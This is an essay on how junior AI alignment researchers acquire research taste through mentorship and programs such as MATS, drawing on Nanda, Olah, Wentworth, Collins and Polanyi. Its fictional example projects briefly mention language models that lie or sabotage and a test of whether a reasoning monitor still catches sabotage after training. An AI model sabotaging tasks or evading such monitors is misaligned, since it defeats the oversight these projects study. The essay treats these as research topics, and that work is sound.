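# Mentorship and apprenticeship as channels for alignment research taste

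## What research taste is and what the apprenticeship claim says

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out when they do not. They disagree about which problems deserve work, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was good. They call the judgment behind such choices research taste. Many of them believe that a junior researcher acquires it mainly by working closely with a mentor, an experienced researcher who regularly supervises the junior's project, and only in small part by reading arguments.

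Suppose a junior researcher has a few months and three possible projects. The first is a lie detector, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, using examples in which the prompt tells the model to lie. The second is a benchmark of how often current models flatter their users. The third would test whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning still catches sabotage after training has shortened that reasoning. Her mentor rejects the first two within a minute. He says the lie detector could score well by detecting the instruction to lie, which appears in every positive example. He is vaguer about the benchmark, which feels to him like a project that ends in a table nobody uses.

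The example is fictional, but the usual argument for having a mentor is similar. According to *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, an essay on careers in the field, testing an idea empirically can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor should sense at once how promising it is. At that rate, the one-minute conversation in the example saved the junior researcher a year, if the mentor was right.

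### The parts of research taste

Some definitions of research taste are broader than others. The one-line entry *Research Taste* on LessWrong, a forum that carries much alignment writing, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Olah and Neel Nanda both work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Nanda has supervised about 60 fellows at MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with alignment mentors.

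In May 2025, Nanda defined taste more broadly, as all the intuitions and judgments a researcher uses to make open-ended decisions in a project when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include which problem to choose, whether to spend another week on an odd result, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, when to drop a line of work, and which of many messy findings to present as the main one. He prefers the broader definition because getting better at one of these decisions often helps with the others.

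Nanda divides taste into four components. Intuition is the quick sense that an idea is exciting, dull or suspicious, and the mentor's verdict on the benchmark came from it. A conceptual framework is knowledge of how the systems and methods work, in enough detail to reason with. The mentor used it to see what else a classifier could learn from those examples, and a researcher can also use it to explain or overrule a gut feeling. The strategic picture is knowledge of which questions are open, what others have tried, and what would count as a new contribution. Conviction is the confidence to keep going through months of failed experiments. Nanda is wary of it because people tend to reach conviction well before their intuitions are reliable enough to justify it.

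Nanda thinks a junior can learn the framework and the strategic picture fairly directly, from papers, teaching material and conversation, and he attributes conviction largely to personality. He thinks intuition develops more slowly, through repeated exposure to decisions and their outcomes, so the apprenticeship claim is most plausible for intuition. He bases these views on his own experience of research and supervision, mostly in interpretability, and offers no measurements.

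How fast people learn to make a judgment depends on how soon they find out whether it was right. Tactical taste is the part of research taste used to choose the next experiment, and feedback on it takes hours or days. When researchers choose which question to work on, known as problem choice, they wait months or years for feedback. A researcher who runs one informative experiment each working day gets feedback on her tactical taste about 200 times a year. If each idea takes six months, she gets feedback on her problem choice twice a year.

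Olah sees this shortage as the basic obstacle to developing taste. He suggests collecting quicker but noisier substitutes, such as a mentor's scores from 1 to 10 for each idea on a list. A mentor can score twenty ideas in an afternoon, while trying them out would take ten years, but each score is an opinion about what would happen.

Such opinions are worth collecting only if experienced researchers share some knowledge of which ideas are good. For *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) first measured how often human experts agree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to chance.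 Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

In 17% of cases, the two researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal. Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave accounted for 23%, and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty for 21%. These two sources are close to what Nanda means by a conceptual framework and a strategic picture. There were only ten raters, and some scored proposals outside their specialty, so agreement among specialists may well be higher. Still, a junior who learns taste from one mentor probably learns that mentor's version of it, and another good researcher might have kept the benchmark and dropped the monitoring test.

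The mentor's objections in the example also differ in how easily he could convey them in writing. A written rationale is an explicit argument for why a problem or a line of research deserves work. His point about the lie detector could go straight into one, as a condition that any better version has to meet. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. His unease about the benchmark is tacit, at least for now. With an hour's effort he might trace it to three earlier benchmarks that changed nobody's plans, and could write that down, or he might find nothing.

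Andy Matuschak's *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* points out that fields that depend on tacit knowledge, such as research and design, tend to have a strong tradition of apprenticeship, and that people often find them very hard to learn any other way. This suggests that apprenticeship may help pass on tacit knowledge, though a field can also keep apprenticeship out of habit or because senior people find junior labour useful.

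### How a mentorship fellowship works

Apprenticeship in alignment now takes place in organised programs, and MATS is the standard example. It has run since late 2021, at first as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars; the initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Applicants first apply to broad research tracks, such as empirical work, theory, or policy and governance. Those who pass this stage apply to streams within a track. Each stream is led by one or more mentors and has an agenda, meaning a connected line of research with a shared view of the problem and how to attack it. Depending on the stream, applicants then face coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks. Streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process turns the rankings into a single offer. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

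The research phase lasts ten weeks on the schedule in MATS's *Autumn 2026* and twelve weeks for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027. In the twelve-week program, junior researchers, called fellows, work 40 hours a week on a research project. They can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, or 12 hours of conversation in 480 hours of work, plus written messages in between. Some mentors give much more time, and two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group whose fellows work in its offices.

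Fellows also get help from people other than their mentor. A research manager on the program's staff meets most fellows and mentors weekly and helps with research strategy and stalled projects. Fellows also share the office, housing and meals with each other. Midway through the program they usually submit a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and presentation. About 80% of applicants get in. By then MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy. It estimates that extensions account for around 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program, so much of that time comes after the period of closest supervision.

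Streams differ in who picks the project, which affects which part of taste a fellow practises. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. A mentor in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, proposes several projects by default and also listens to pitches. In the largest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. A fellow with an assigned project can finish the program with much better tactical taste but almost no practice at choosing problems. Comparing pitches for a week gives a fellow some of that practice, but only with projects that experienced researchers have already filtered.

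### Three strengths of the claim

People can mean different things when they say that taste comes from mentors. Their claims differ most in what they imply about an able researcher who never has a mentor.

The strongest version of the claim is that some research judgment can only be learned under supervision. John Wentworth argues for this in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), an account of taking on an apprentice for hard research problems. His argument concerns what he calls illegible skills, which are habits so ingrained that the teacher does not notice them and so cannot write them down. The student has to watch the teacher work, try the same thing and get corrected, ideally every day. Wentworth accepts that mentoring often just speeds up what a textbook or a project could also teach, but he calls one-to-one mentorship "basically the only channel" for illegible skills.

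This claim is narrower than it sounds, since someone could accept all of it and still believe that illegible skills make up only a tenth of research taste. It also doesn't explain how the first person to have each skill learned it without a mentor to copy. Wentworth could reasonably answer that the first person needed rare luck or many years of trial and error. But that answer concedes that practice can teach the skill, and the dispute is then about how long practice takes and how many people ever learn it that way.

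The middle version of the claim is that supervision is the main channel, though not the only one. Most people who acquire good taste get most of it from working with someone who has it. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* advises finding a mentor based on a similar belief, that having one is a key part of getting good at generating research agendas. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* gives a first-hand report that fits this version. Its author worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, and gradually absorbed a sense of what senior colleagues there thought important and interesting. The same passage also says that a newcomer can get some of this from papers.

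The middle version leaves unclear who passes on research taste. In a comment on the PhD essay, a defender of doctoral training lists classes and lab mates alongside the advisor. The commenter adds that many students whose advisors lacked important qualities became fine researchers, and that PhD admissions may partly explain this. If students learn much of their taste from classmates and colleagues, then close contact with researchers matters, but contact with one senior mentor matters less than the apprenticeship picture implies.

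In the weakest version of the claim, practice and reading teach the same judgment as supervision, but a mentor gets the junior researcher there sooner. Nanda's position is close to this. He calls mentors perhaps the biggest accelerator and compares their advice to labelled examples for a learner who would otherwise depend on slow trial and error. But he also expects people to learn from their own projects, from reading papers critically and from arguing with peers. Even under this version, if researchers find out only twice a year whether they chose a good problem, learning without a mentor might take longer than some are willing to wait. For them, the practical advice would be the same as under the strongest version.

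### What would tell the versions apart

The three versions make different predictions about people without mentors, and about what happens when those people read mentors' reasons.

| Version | Able researchers without a mentor, after years of practice | Effect of giving them mentors' written rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Only channel | Still lack certain skills | None on those skills |
| Main channel | Most remain behind, a few catch up | Small |
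| Accelerator | Catch up, but later | Considerable; the delay shrinks |

All three predict that researchers with mentors will be ahead early on, so a comparison at a single moment cannot distinguish between them. A convincing study would take applicants of similar ability, assign mentors to some of them by lottery, give the others the mentors' written rationales and the same time and money for research, and then follow everyone for years to see whether the gap closes. Without the lottery, selection could produce the whole result, because a program that picks its fellows through work tests and interviews will have successful alumni even if the mentors teach them nothing.

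Measuring taste is harder. The easiest way is to check whether a junior researcher agrees with her mentor, but that rewards deference, where she adopts his conclusion because it is his and could not reconstruct the reasons. A better test would use problems on which the mentor has never given an opinion, and would score her choices by how the projects turned out. A panel of other researchers could judge her choices in place of outcomes, but this would introduce the problem of low agreement that Baig and colleagues measured. Illegible skills are also difficult to test because nobody can write an exam for a skill they cannot name. Researchers would have to infer such a skill from a lasting difference in decisions that knowledge, practice and selection do not explain.

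A three-month fellowship is long enough for hundreds of small experimental decisions to prove right or wrong, so a program could in principle detect growth in its fellows' tactical taste before they leave. But three months is too short to tell whether most of their choices of problem were good.

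## How judgment passes from mentor to junior researcher

The junior researcher in the example now knows what her mentor thinks of three projects. Her own judgment has improved only if she can do well on a fourth project that he has never seen, and his verdicts alone may not teach her to do that. If she concludes only that he dislikes benchmarks, she has learned very little.

### Predicting the answer before hearing it

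Nanda advises junior researchers to guess what a mentor will say, and why, before asking. Suppose the junior researcher has started on the third project, which tests whether a monitor still catches sabotage after training has shortened the model's written reasoning. Her first result (fictional, like the project) looks dramatic. The monitor caught 80% of the sabotage before the training and 55% after it. She could now repeat the test on two more models or read through the cases the monitor missed. Before the meeting, she writes down that her mentor will want the extra models, because a result on one model proves little, and that she is about 70% sure of this.

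He asks her instead to rerun the monitor on both versions of the model, showing it only the model's actions. The training may have made the sabotage itself subtler. If the monitor's performance drops just as much between the two versions without the reasoning, the shorter reasoning is probably not the cause.

She repeats this back in her own words, saying that she should find out whether the sabotage became harder to spot before she blames the short reasoning. He says that is half of his reasoning. The other half is that the rerun takes an afternoon and could invalidate the whole result, while the extra models would take two weeks, so the rerun goes first. He had not mentioned this until she paraphrased him. Nanda says that repeatedly paraphrasing people and asking what is still missing is one of his most effective tactics for learning from them.

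Then she compares her guess with his answer. She was thinking about how much evidence she had, while he was thinking about what else the training might have changed. His objection to the lie detector came from a similar question about what else the classifier might have learned from its examples. After two such cases, she can ask this kind of question about her next result before he does.

Writing the prediction down matters because an answer tends to sound obvious once somebody has given it. Without her note, she might leave the meeting believing that she would have thought of the rerun herself. Predicting his reasons as well lets her notice when her guess was right for the wrong reason, as it would have been if he had asked for the extra models only because reviewers would insist on them.

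How easily a junior researcher can resolve a disagreement with her mentor depends on what caused it. Baig and colleagues found that 9% of the disagreements they analysed arose because one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. If that is the only cause, her mentor can name the paper. Disagreements about how a technique or a future model will behave are harder to resolve. He can tell her what he expects in a minute, but she needs more evidence than one meeting offers to decide whether she agrees.

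### Labels and project outcomes

Nanda compares a mentor's advice to the labelled examples in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples that come with the right answer. He sees a researcher's own projects as more like reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives a reward later. On this view, a beginner's intuition resembles an untrained network, which needs many varied examples before its outputs are useful.

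Suppose a fellow predicts five of her mentor's judgments each week for 12 weeks. She gets 60 corrections, while her own research gives her one or two project outcomes in the same time.

Project outcomes are also harder to learn from than a mentor's corrections. A project that fails after three months gives a junior researcher one bad result for several hundred decisions, and the fault could lie in the question, the dataset or a bug from the second week. A mentor's correction concerns a single decision, and it often comes before she has spent any time acting on it.

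On the other hand, the 60 corrections will probably teach her fewer than 60 lessons, because some will repeat. If he raises the same objection every week, she has probably learned it by the fourth. Most of her questions will also be about experiments once the project is under way. If only one prediction a week is about which problems deserve work, she ends with 48 corrections to her tactical taste and 12 to her choice of problems. The 12 could easily be more useful than the 48, because she has almost no other feedback on problem choice, while her own experiments would have supplied many of the tactical corrections within days.

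In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah describes an exercise in which a mentor scores a list of ideas, and calls it probably the most useful exercise for developing taste. All the feedback is on ideas, where feedback is scarcest. Olah also wants the junior researcher to think about the ideas on which she and the mentor disagree, and then discuss them.

Such a discussion can be short. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and an hour to discuss them in pairs, or about four minutes of discussion per proposal. At that pace, discussing five judgments would take 20 minutes of a weekly meeting. Questions about a project in progress usually take longer, because the mentor first has to hear what happened.

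The comparison with labelled data is weakest where it treats the mentor's answer as a label, since he could be wrong. Other sources of feedback depend less on one person's opinion. Schulman, in *How to do research*, an essay for machine learning researchers, says that researchers develop taste in problems by watching which ideas prosper and which ones people forget. Olah also suggests that the junior researcher notice when somebody else tries an idea she has had, and compare the result with what she expected. She gets this feedback without testing the idea herself, but she cannot choose when it arrives, and she often has to work out on her own why the idea succeeded or failed.

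A junior researcher needs her mentor's explanations because verdicts alone can teach shortcuts. Baig and colleagues gave language models examples of which proposals researchers preferred, which helped some models but not others. In their written justifications, the models often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Unlike the models, a junior researcher can ask her mentor why, but if she only collects his verdicts, she may end up with similar rules.

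### Skills the mentor cannot describe

In the comments under *The Apprentice Experiment*, Wentworth separates illegible skills from the things that a mentor only speeds up.

The mentor's advice about the monitor helped her learn sooner something she might have learned without him. He could give his reasons in two sentences, and a book on experimental method would cover the general point. A reviewer might also have raised the problem a few months later. Wentworth argues that a textbook only has room to warn against the most common mistakes, while a mentor can point out the one she is making now. Wentworth recommends that the mentor then explain the general pattern behind the mistake.

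For illegible skills, the mentor and the junior take turns at the same task, in either order. Wentworth expects that often neither will be able to say what the mentor does differently, but that the junior will pick up enough to imitate it.

In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, he suggests that many of these skills consist of keeping track of extra information while working. Someone operating a machine estimates its internal state, and someone in a conversation estimates the other person's mood and attention. A researcher looking at a plot might keep a running list of explanations for it other than her hypothesis.

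If that is right, a junior could try asking her mentor what he keeps track of. A commenter on *What Are You Tracking in Your Head* warns that this is harder than it sounds, because experts have often forgotten how much a beginner doesn't know. In another passage from the comments, the writer describes keeping track of where a knife could go if it slipped, and noticing this mainly when other people fail to do it. A mentor may discover his own habits the same way, by watching a junior work without them, so he should spend some time watching her as well as letting her watch him.

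A mentor who has noticed a skill may be able to turn it into an exercise. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, describes the program's workshops so that other people can do the exercises on their own. Because the participant attended in person, the account cannot show how much a reader would get from the exercises alone.

### Does problem choice need demonstration?

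Wentworth's examples of illegible skills are mostly working habits. He found that his apprentice lacked one of them, the use of prototypical examples, or keeping a typical concrete case in mind while working with an abstract idea. He taught problem choice through explicit exercises. In *The Apprentice Experiment*, he describes having the apprentice read lists of unsolved problems on Wikipedia and a university's entire course catalogue, and say which science fiction technologies he would like to have. Wentworth later thought he should have assigned problems at the start and taught problem choice afterwards.

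Demonstration also suits working habits better than problem selection because a mentor may read plots and plan experiments every day. A junior can watch him many times, copy him, and see within a week whether her own version worked. But he may commit to a new problem only once or twice a year, after weeks of thinking that nobody else sees.

However, the mentor reacts to possible problems all the time, when he hears pitches, skims abstracts or answers the junior researcher's messages. His unease about the flattery benchmark may come from a habit he has never put into words. Perhaps, whenever he hears about a benchmark, he imagines what readers of the results would do differently. After watching him react to thirty pitches, she might start doing the same. That habit would directly improve her choice of problems.

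Much of the rest of problem choice is legible in Wentworth's sense. A mentor can tell a junior researcher what others have tried and how he expects AI to develop, though she might adopt that last belief too easily. I think these examples show that demonstration mainly passes on working habits, including some that shape quick reactions to new ideas. But the examples are few, and most come from one mentor.

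Working closely with a senior researcher can also improve a junior's choice of problems, even if the senior researcher doesn't demonstrate or explain anything. *Practicing AI research* reports that working with an incredibly successful researcher forced an improvement in taste, because such people are not interested in incremental ideas. A junior who wants the senior researcher's time has to bring better ideas, and she learns to drop the weak ones before the meeting. The risk is that she learns what interests him, which may differ from what matters.

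### Cognitive apprenticeship

Educational researchers have worked out in more detail how to teach a skill that is mostly mental. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) started from a study of tailors in West Africa. The apprentice first watches the master make a garment (modelling), then tries it himself while the master gives hints and help (coaching). As he improves, the master withdraws the help (fading).

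An apprentice tailor can see where the scissors go, but problem solving gives a learner much less to watch, as AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later article on the same method, points out. Collins and colleagues therefore think experts have to show their reasoning as well as let learners watch them work.

Their example closest to research is Alan Schoenfeld's course in mathematical problem solving for college students. He challenged students to find difficult problems, and at the start of each class he offered to solve one in front of them. Sometimes he floundered, so the students saw the dead ends that textbook solutions leave out and how he dealt with them. After solving a problem, he went back over the solution and pointed out where he had considered alternatives and why he had tried one before another. Students then did the same for their homework.

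When the students worked in small groups, Schoenfeld typically asked them what they were doing, why they were doing it, and how success would help them solve the problem. They gradually came to expect these questions and to ask them without him. A research mentor could use the same questions. In the monitoring project, the junior could easily have said that she wanted to test two more models to see whether the drop was general. She would have had more trouble explaining how those tests would show that shorter reasoning caused the drop.

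Coaching also depends on giving no more help than the learner needs. Collins and colleagues describe a reading teacher who wants a student to ask a question about a text. She sees whether the student can do it alone. If not, she suggests starting with "why" or "how", and then a simple "why" question about a character. She supplies a question only if that fails, and the student then has to rephrase it. The mentor in the earlier example supplied the answer straight away. He could have asked what else the training might have changed and given the junior researcher a minute to think.

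The choice of problem comes last in this approach. Collins and colleagues want teachers to eventually let students set their own problems, but they warn that students first need to learn how to explore a field. Similarly, the apprentice tailors sewed garments from precut pieces before they learned to cut the cloth. This order let them see how a whole garment fits together.

Some alignment fellowships also start fellows on projects that experienced researchers have already defined. Baig and colleagues describe the proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for Anthropic's fellows. Each is about 700 words long and sets out a project for one or two people over four months, with a compute budget of $15,000 a month. A fellow who completes such a project has seen how a question chosen by an experienced researcher turns into a result.

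The classroom examples come from reading, writing and mathematics, where a teacher can often judge an answer the same day. A mentor who thinks aloud about a new research problem cannot yet show how his choice will turn out. He could use his old projects instead, describing what he knew when he had to choose, letting the junior researcher decide, and then telling her what happened. She would get feedback from a real outcome within an hour. However, he might remember his successes better than his failures, and he usually could not say how the projects he turned down would have gone.

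### How the process fails

In a weekly meeting, a junior researcher may hear her mentor's verdict without seeing how he reached it, and he may not learn about decisions she has made. Suppose she excludes forty odd-looking transcripts from her analysis on Tuesday. She does not think of this as a decision, so she does not mention it in her slides, and on Friday he approves a plot that depends on it. If he had been sitting next to her, he might have asked about the transcripts at once.

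Few mentors have time for the daily contact that Wentworth recommends, but teammates can provide some of it. In *MATS Models* he describes putting participants in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who facilitates and distils the work. He later wrote that, with the same amount of his attention, people stayed much more focused when about three of them worked on the same problem in one room, nearly full-time. A teammate could easily notice the missing transcripts, but would be less able to show the junior researcher how an experienced researcher would react.

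Predictions can fail by being too vague. If a junior researcher writes that her mentor will have concerns about the baseline, almost anything he says will seem to confirm it. Predictions can also turn into guesses about what the mentor will accept. Olah has met PhD students who try to adapt their interests to what their advisor will accept. He thinks this leads to ideas that are good compromises rather than good research, and deprives the students of a chance to build taste.

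The mentor's explanation can mislead the junior researcher too. If he reacted before he had a reason, he may come up with a respectable one when she asks. He might say that benchmarks rarely change anyone's plans when he simply finds them dull. Admitting that he does not know would be more useful, because she could then look for a pattern across several of his reactions. Paraphrasing his reason back to him does not always expose the problem, since a tired mentor may agree with a version that is only roughly right. A stricter check is for her to apply his reason to a new case before he comments on it.

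A mentor can also help too much. With a deadline three weeks away, he might choose the junior researcher's next experiment, fix her code and rewrite the abstract. The paper would improve, but she would have made few decisions herself. Leaving her stuck for two weeks would not teach her much either. Wentworth calls this a delicate balance and often prefers asking questions to giving directions. Asking questions takes patience, especially from a mentor who wants the result for his own research.

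Finally, when she takes his advice, she usually doesn't find out what would have happened otherwise. Nobody builds the lie detector, so neither of them learns whether his objection was correct. She could spend two days building a small version and include test cases in which the model is told to lie but tells the truth. If the detector reports a lie in those cases too, he was probably right.

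## How much of research taste can be written down

The mentor's advice to the junior researcher so far would fit on one page. For instance, he told her to ask what else the training might have changed, and to start with the test that takes fewer resources. If reading that page would have taught her as much as the meetings did, she needed a good document more than a mentor. The best-known evidence that documents are not enough comes from physicists who tried to copy a laser.

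### Copying a laser from published papers

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA laser. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique reached Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people in all of them and later in five North American laboratories.

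Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had unpublished reports to work from. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

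Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. Collins describes one in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows a wire between a large capacitor and the upper electrode, but not how long the wire can be. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and the laser failed. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too.

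Contact with a working laboratory could also mislead. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group made one with pieces of aluminium banister rail.

Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. He also warned that he had chosen a case that suited his argument, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was embodied in visible equipment. Later, an article gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article first telephoned the people who wrote it, and then changed the material of the electrodes. Collins published before he knew whether that laser worked.

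Collins's study is good evidence that people copying a difficult technique need contact with someone who has mastered it. It is weaker evidence for apprenticeship, since only four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories involved anyone moving for a longer period.

Laser builders also got quick feedback, which people choosing alignment problems lack. According to Collins, a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so a builder who had misunderstood a paper soon found out. When Collins turned to gravitational-wave detectors in 1972, physicists were still arguing about whether a good detector should detect anything. A junior researcher who misreads advice about choosing problems is closer to the detector builders' situation, and may not notice her mistake for years.

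### Polanyi's argument

Writing might also fall short for a more general reason. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who trained as a chemist, held that we know more than we can tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) repeats his standard example, that he knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot say how he keeps his balance.

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* connects this to attention. When we recognise something, we focus on the whole and are only marginally aware of the clues that make it up. If we focus on the clues instead, they look different. The mentor's unease about the flattery benchmark may work this way. He reacts to the whole project, and if he lists what bothers him, no single item may look serious enough to explain his reaction.

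In a passage quoted in LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, Polanyi describes the rules of an art as maxims, which help only people who can fit them into their practical knowledge of it. "Run the quick test first" is a maxim in this sense. A junior researcher can follow it only if she can already think of a quick test that could overturn her result. Polanyi thought that an apprentice who imitates a master also picks up rules that the master himself does not know.

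Polanyi applied his idea of tacit knowledge to the choice of problems. His argument, reproduced in Rekveld's *more Meno*, starts from a paradox in Plato. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't know, you cannot expect to find it. Since researchers do find and solve good problems, Polanyi concluded that they must know things they cannot state.

*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) replies that one can escape the paradox without tacit knowledge. A simple way out is that a person can know what an answer must look like without knowing the answer. For example, the junior researcher can say exactly what result would show that shorter reasoning weakens a monitor before anyone has run the test. This seems to answer the logical puzzle, but it doesn't explain how her mentor sensed that this question deserved months of work and the benchmark didn't. Polanyi could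 still be right that such a sense is partly tacit.

How much his view rules out writing a skill down depends on what he meant by calling its rules unspecifiable. LSE distinguishes a weak reading, that people can follow the rules without being able to state them, from a strong reading, that nobody could ever state them. The bicycle example supports only the weak reading, because a physicist may be able to explain how the rider balances even if the rider cannot. Similarly, someone who studied the mentor's decisions might be able to write down rules that the mentor follows without knowing it.

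### Which kind of tacit knowledge is problem choice?

Collins later decided that his early work had treated three kinds of tacit knowledge as one. He calls them relational, somatic and collective in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realise the other person needs to hear it. Collins thinks people can easily put it into words, at least a bit at a time, and says that a lot of what the laser builders learned from each other was of this kind. This weakens the laser study as a case against writing, because once somebody knew that the length of the wire mattered, they could have conveyed it in one sentence.

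Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins believes that science could explain it in principle, though few beginners could learn to balance by reading the explanation.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on belonging to a community. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but the judgment of how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats it. He does not expect anyone to put this kind of knowledge fully into words. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, which does not require knowledge that belongs to a group.

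Much of the knowledge a mentor uses to choose problems looks relational. He may know that two groups tried a similar lie detector and dropped it without publishing, or that a lab has unpublished results on short reasoning. Nobody has written these things down, because failed projects rarely become papers, but he would mention them if they came up. Very little of the knowledge is bodily. The closest example is probably his quick unease about a project, if hundreds of past projects have shaped that reaction in ways he cannot inspect.

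His sense of what other researchers would count as progress could be collective. But a community can only pass on judgments its members share, and the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on which of two proposals was better only about half the time. If alignment researchers share a sense of which projects are good, it must be weak, though a single laboratory may have a stronger one.

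Much of what a mentor knows about choosing problems can probably be written down, but it is hard to write down all at once. The mentor knows thousands of relevant facts and cannot tell in advance which ones a reader lacks. In a meeting, he can tell from the junior researcher's plan. If she proposes building a lie detector, for example, he remembers that two groups tried and gave up.

### Writing down how hard something was

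A second case suggests how authors could write down more of what they know. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep ringing for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team in Glasgow succeeded in 1999, after members of each team had visited the other.

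Some of what the Glasgow team learned was easy to describe. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. Their Russian visitor pumped for half as long on trial runs and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Other lessons were harder to put into words, such as how much grease to leave on the thread that held the crystal.

The team leader thought the most important lesson was patience. When a morning's runs kept giving the same value, his group had been tempted to accept it, but the visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result.

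Collins suggests that papers should state how hard a result was to get. Authors could report how many months and failed set-ups the first success took, and how many runs a success takes them now. These figures would not teach a technique such as greasing a thread, but a reader whose first thirty attempts failed would know whether to keep going. Personal contact was not strictly necessary even in this case, since an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999.

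Alignment researchers could easily do the same. Suppose a paper on monitoring mentioned that the team spent seven weeks on four other questions and that the method failed for the first month. A junior researcher whose project has gone badly for two weeks would then have some idea of whether that is unusual. Most published papers give her almost nothing to compare herself with when deciding whether to drop a project.

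### Asking what the expert is attending to

Wentworth is more optimistic about putting skills into words. In *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, he argues that experts can describe fairly well what they keep track of while they work, if someone asks the right question.

His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who was good at catching errors in what mathematicians told him. As they listed the conditions of a theorem, Feynman imagined a ball that changed colour or grew hair to fit each one. When they reached the conclusion, he checked whether it was true of his ball. A student who asked Feynman how he caught the errors might have learned nothing, because Feynman could have assumed that everyone thinks this way. If the student had asked what he was tracking, Feynman could have described his habit of building an example.

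A reader can try this technique after reading one paragraph about it. If most illegible skills are like it, they are relational in Collins's sense, and people haven't written them down mainly because nobody asked. Wentworth presents this as a hypothesis and does not argue for it at length.

Several commenters under the post doubted that asking experts about their skills is enough. One compared it to asking a centipede how it walks, and thought Feynman was unusually good at observing himself. Another pointed out that experts often experience these skills as simply knowing what is going on, and may answer that they just pay attention.

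A third commenter recommended Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, a set of interview techniques for drawing out expertise. The interviewer gets the expert to divide a task into parts and identify the ones that take difficult thinking, then asks how expertise shows in the task and collects examples. Someone could interview the mentor this way about the last five projects he turned down, asking what he noticed first and what would have changed his mind.

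His answers might still be wrong. To check them, the interviewer could write them up as rules and use the rules to predict his verdicts on ten new proposals. If the predictions are poor, the rules leave out something he responds to. If they are good, other people can use the rules without meeting him, although the test doesn't show that his verdicts are right.

Olah recommends a less formal version, in which junior researchers interview the people around them about how they pick problems and, with permission, publish the best interviews. He suggests that PhD students do this with visiting researchers instead of pitching their own projects.

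### Guides and heuristics

LessWrong now has a page of writing on research taste, including advice from experienced researchers, a research journal, an interview about conceptual work and a list of eleven heuristics for choosing alignment projects. Some of this writing is used in teaching. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, assigns several such guides in one week of a course and expects participants to be able to apply the advice afterwards.

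Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* consists of four posts, on the stages of a project, useful mindsets, research taste and writing papers. The first post focuses on decisions such as what to do next and when to give up, which technical tutorials tend to leave out. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) collects advice that Ethan Perez, who runs alignment experiments on language models, has given to people he works with. He lists the criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet, with rough weights for their importance, and says they apply to his own highly experimental research. A reader learns from this list what one experienced researcher values, which a new collaborator might otherwise take months to work out.

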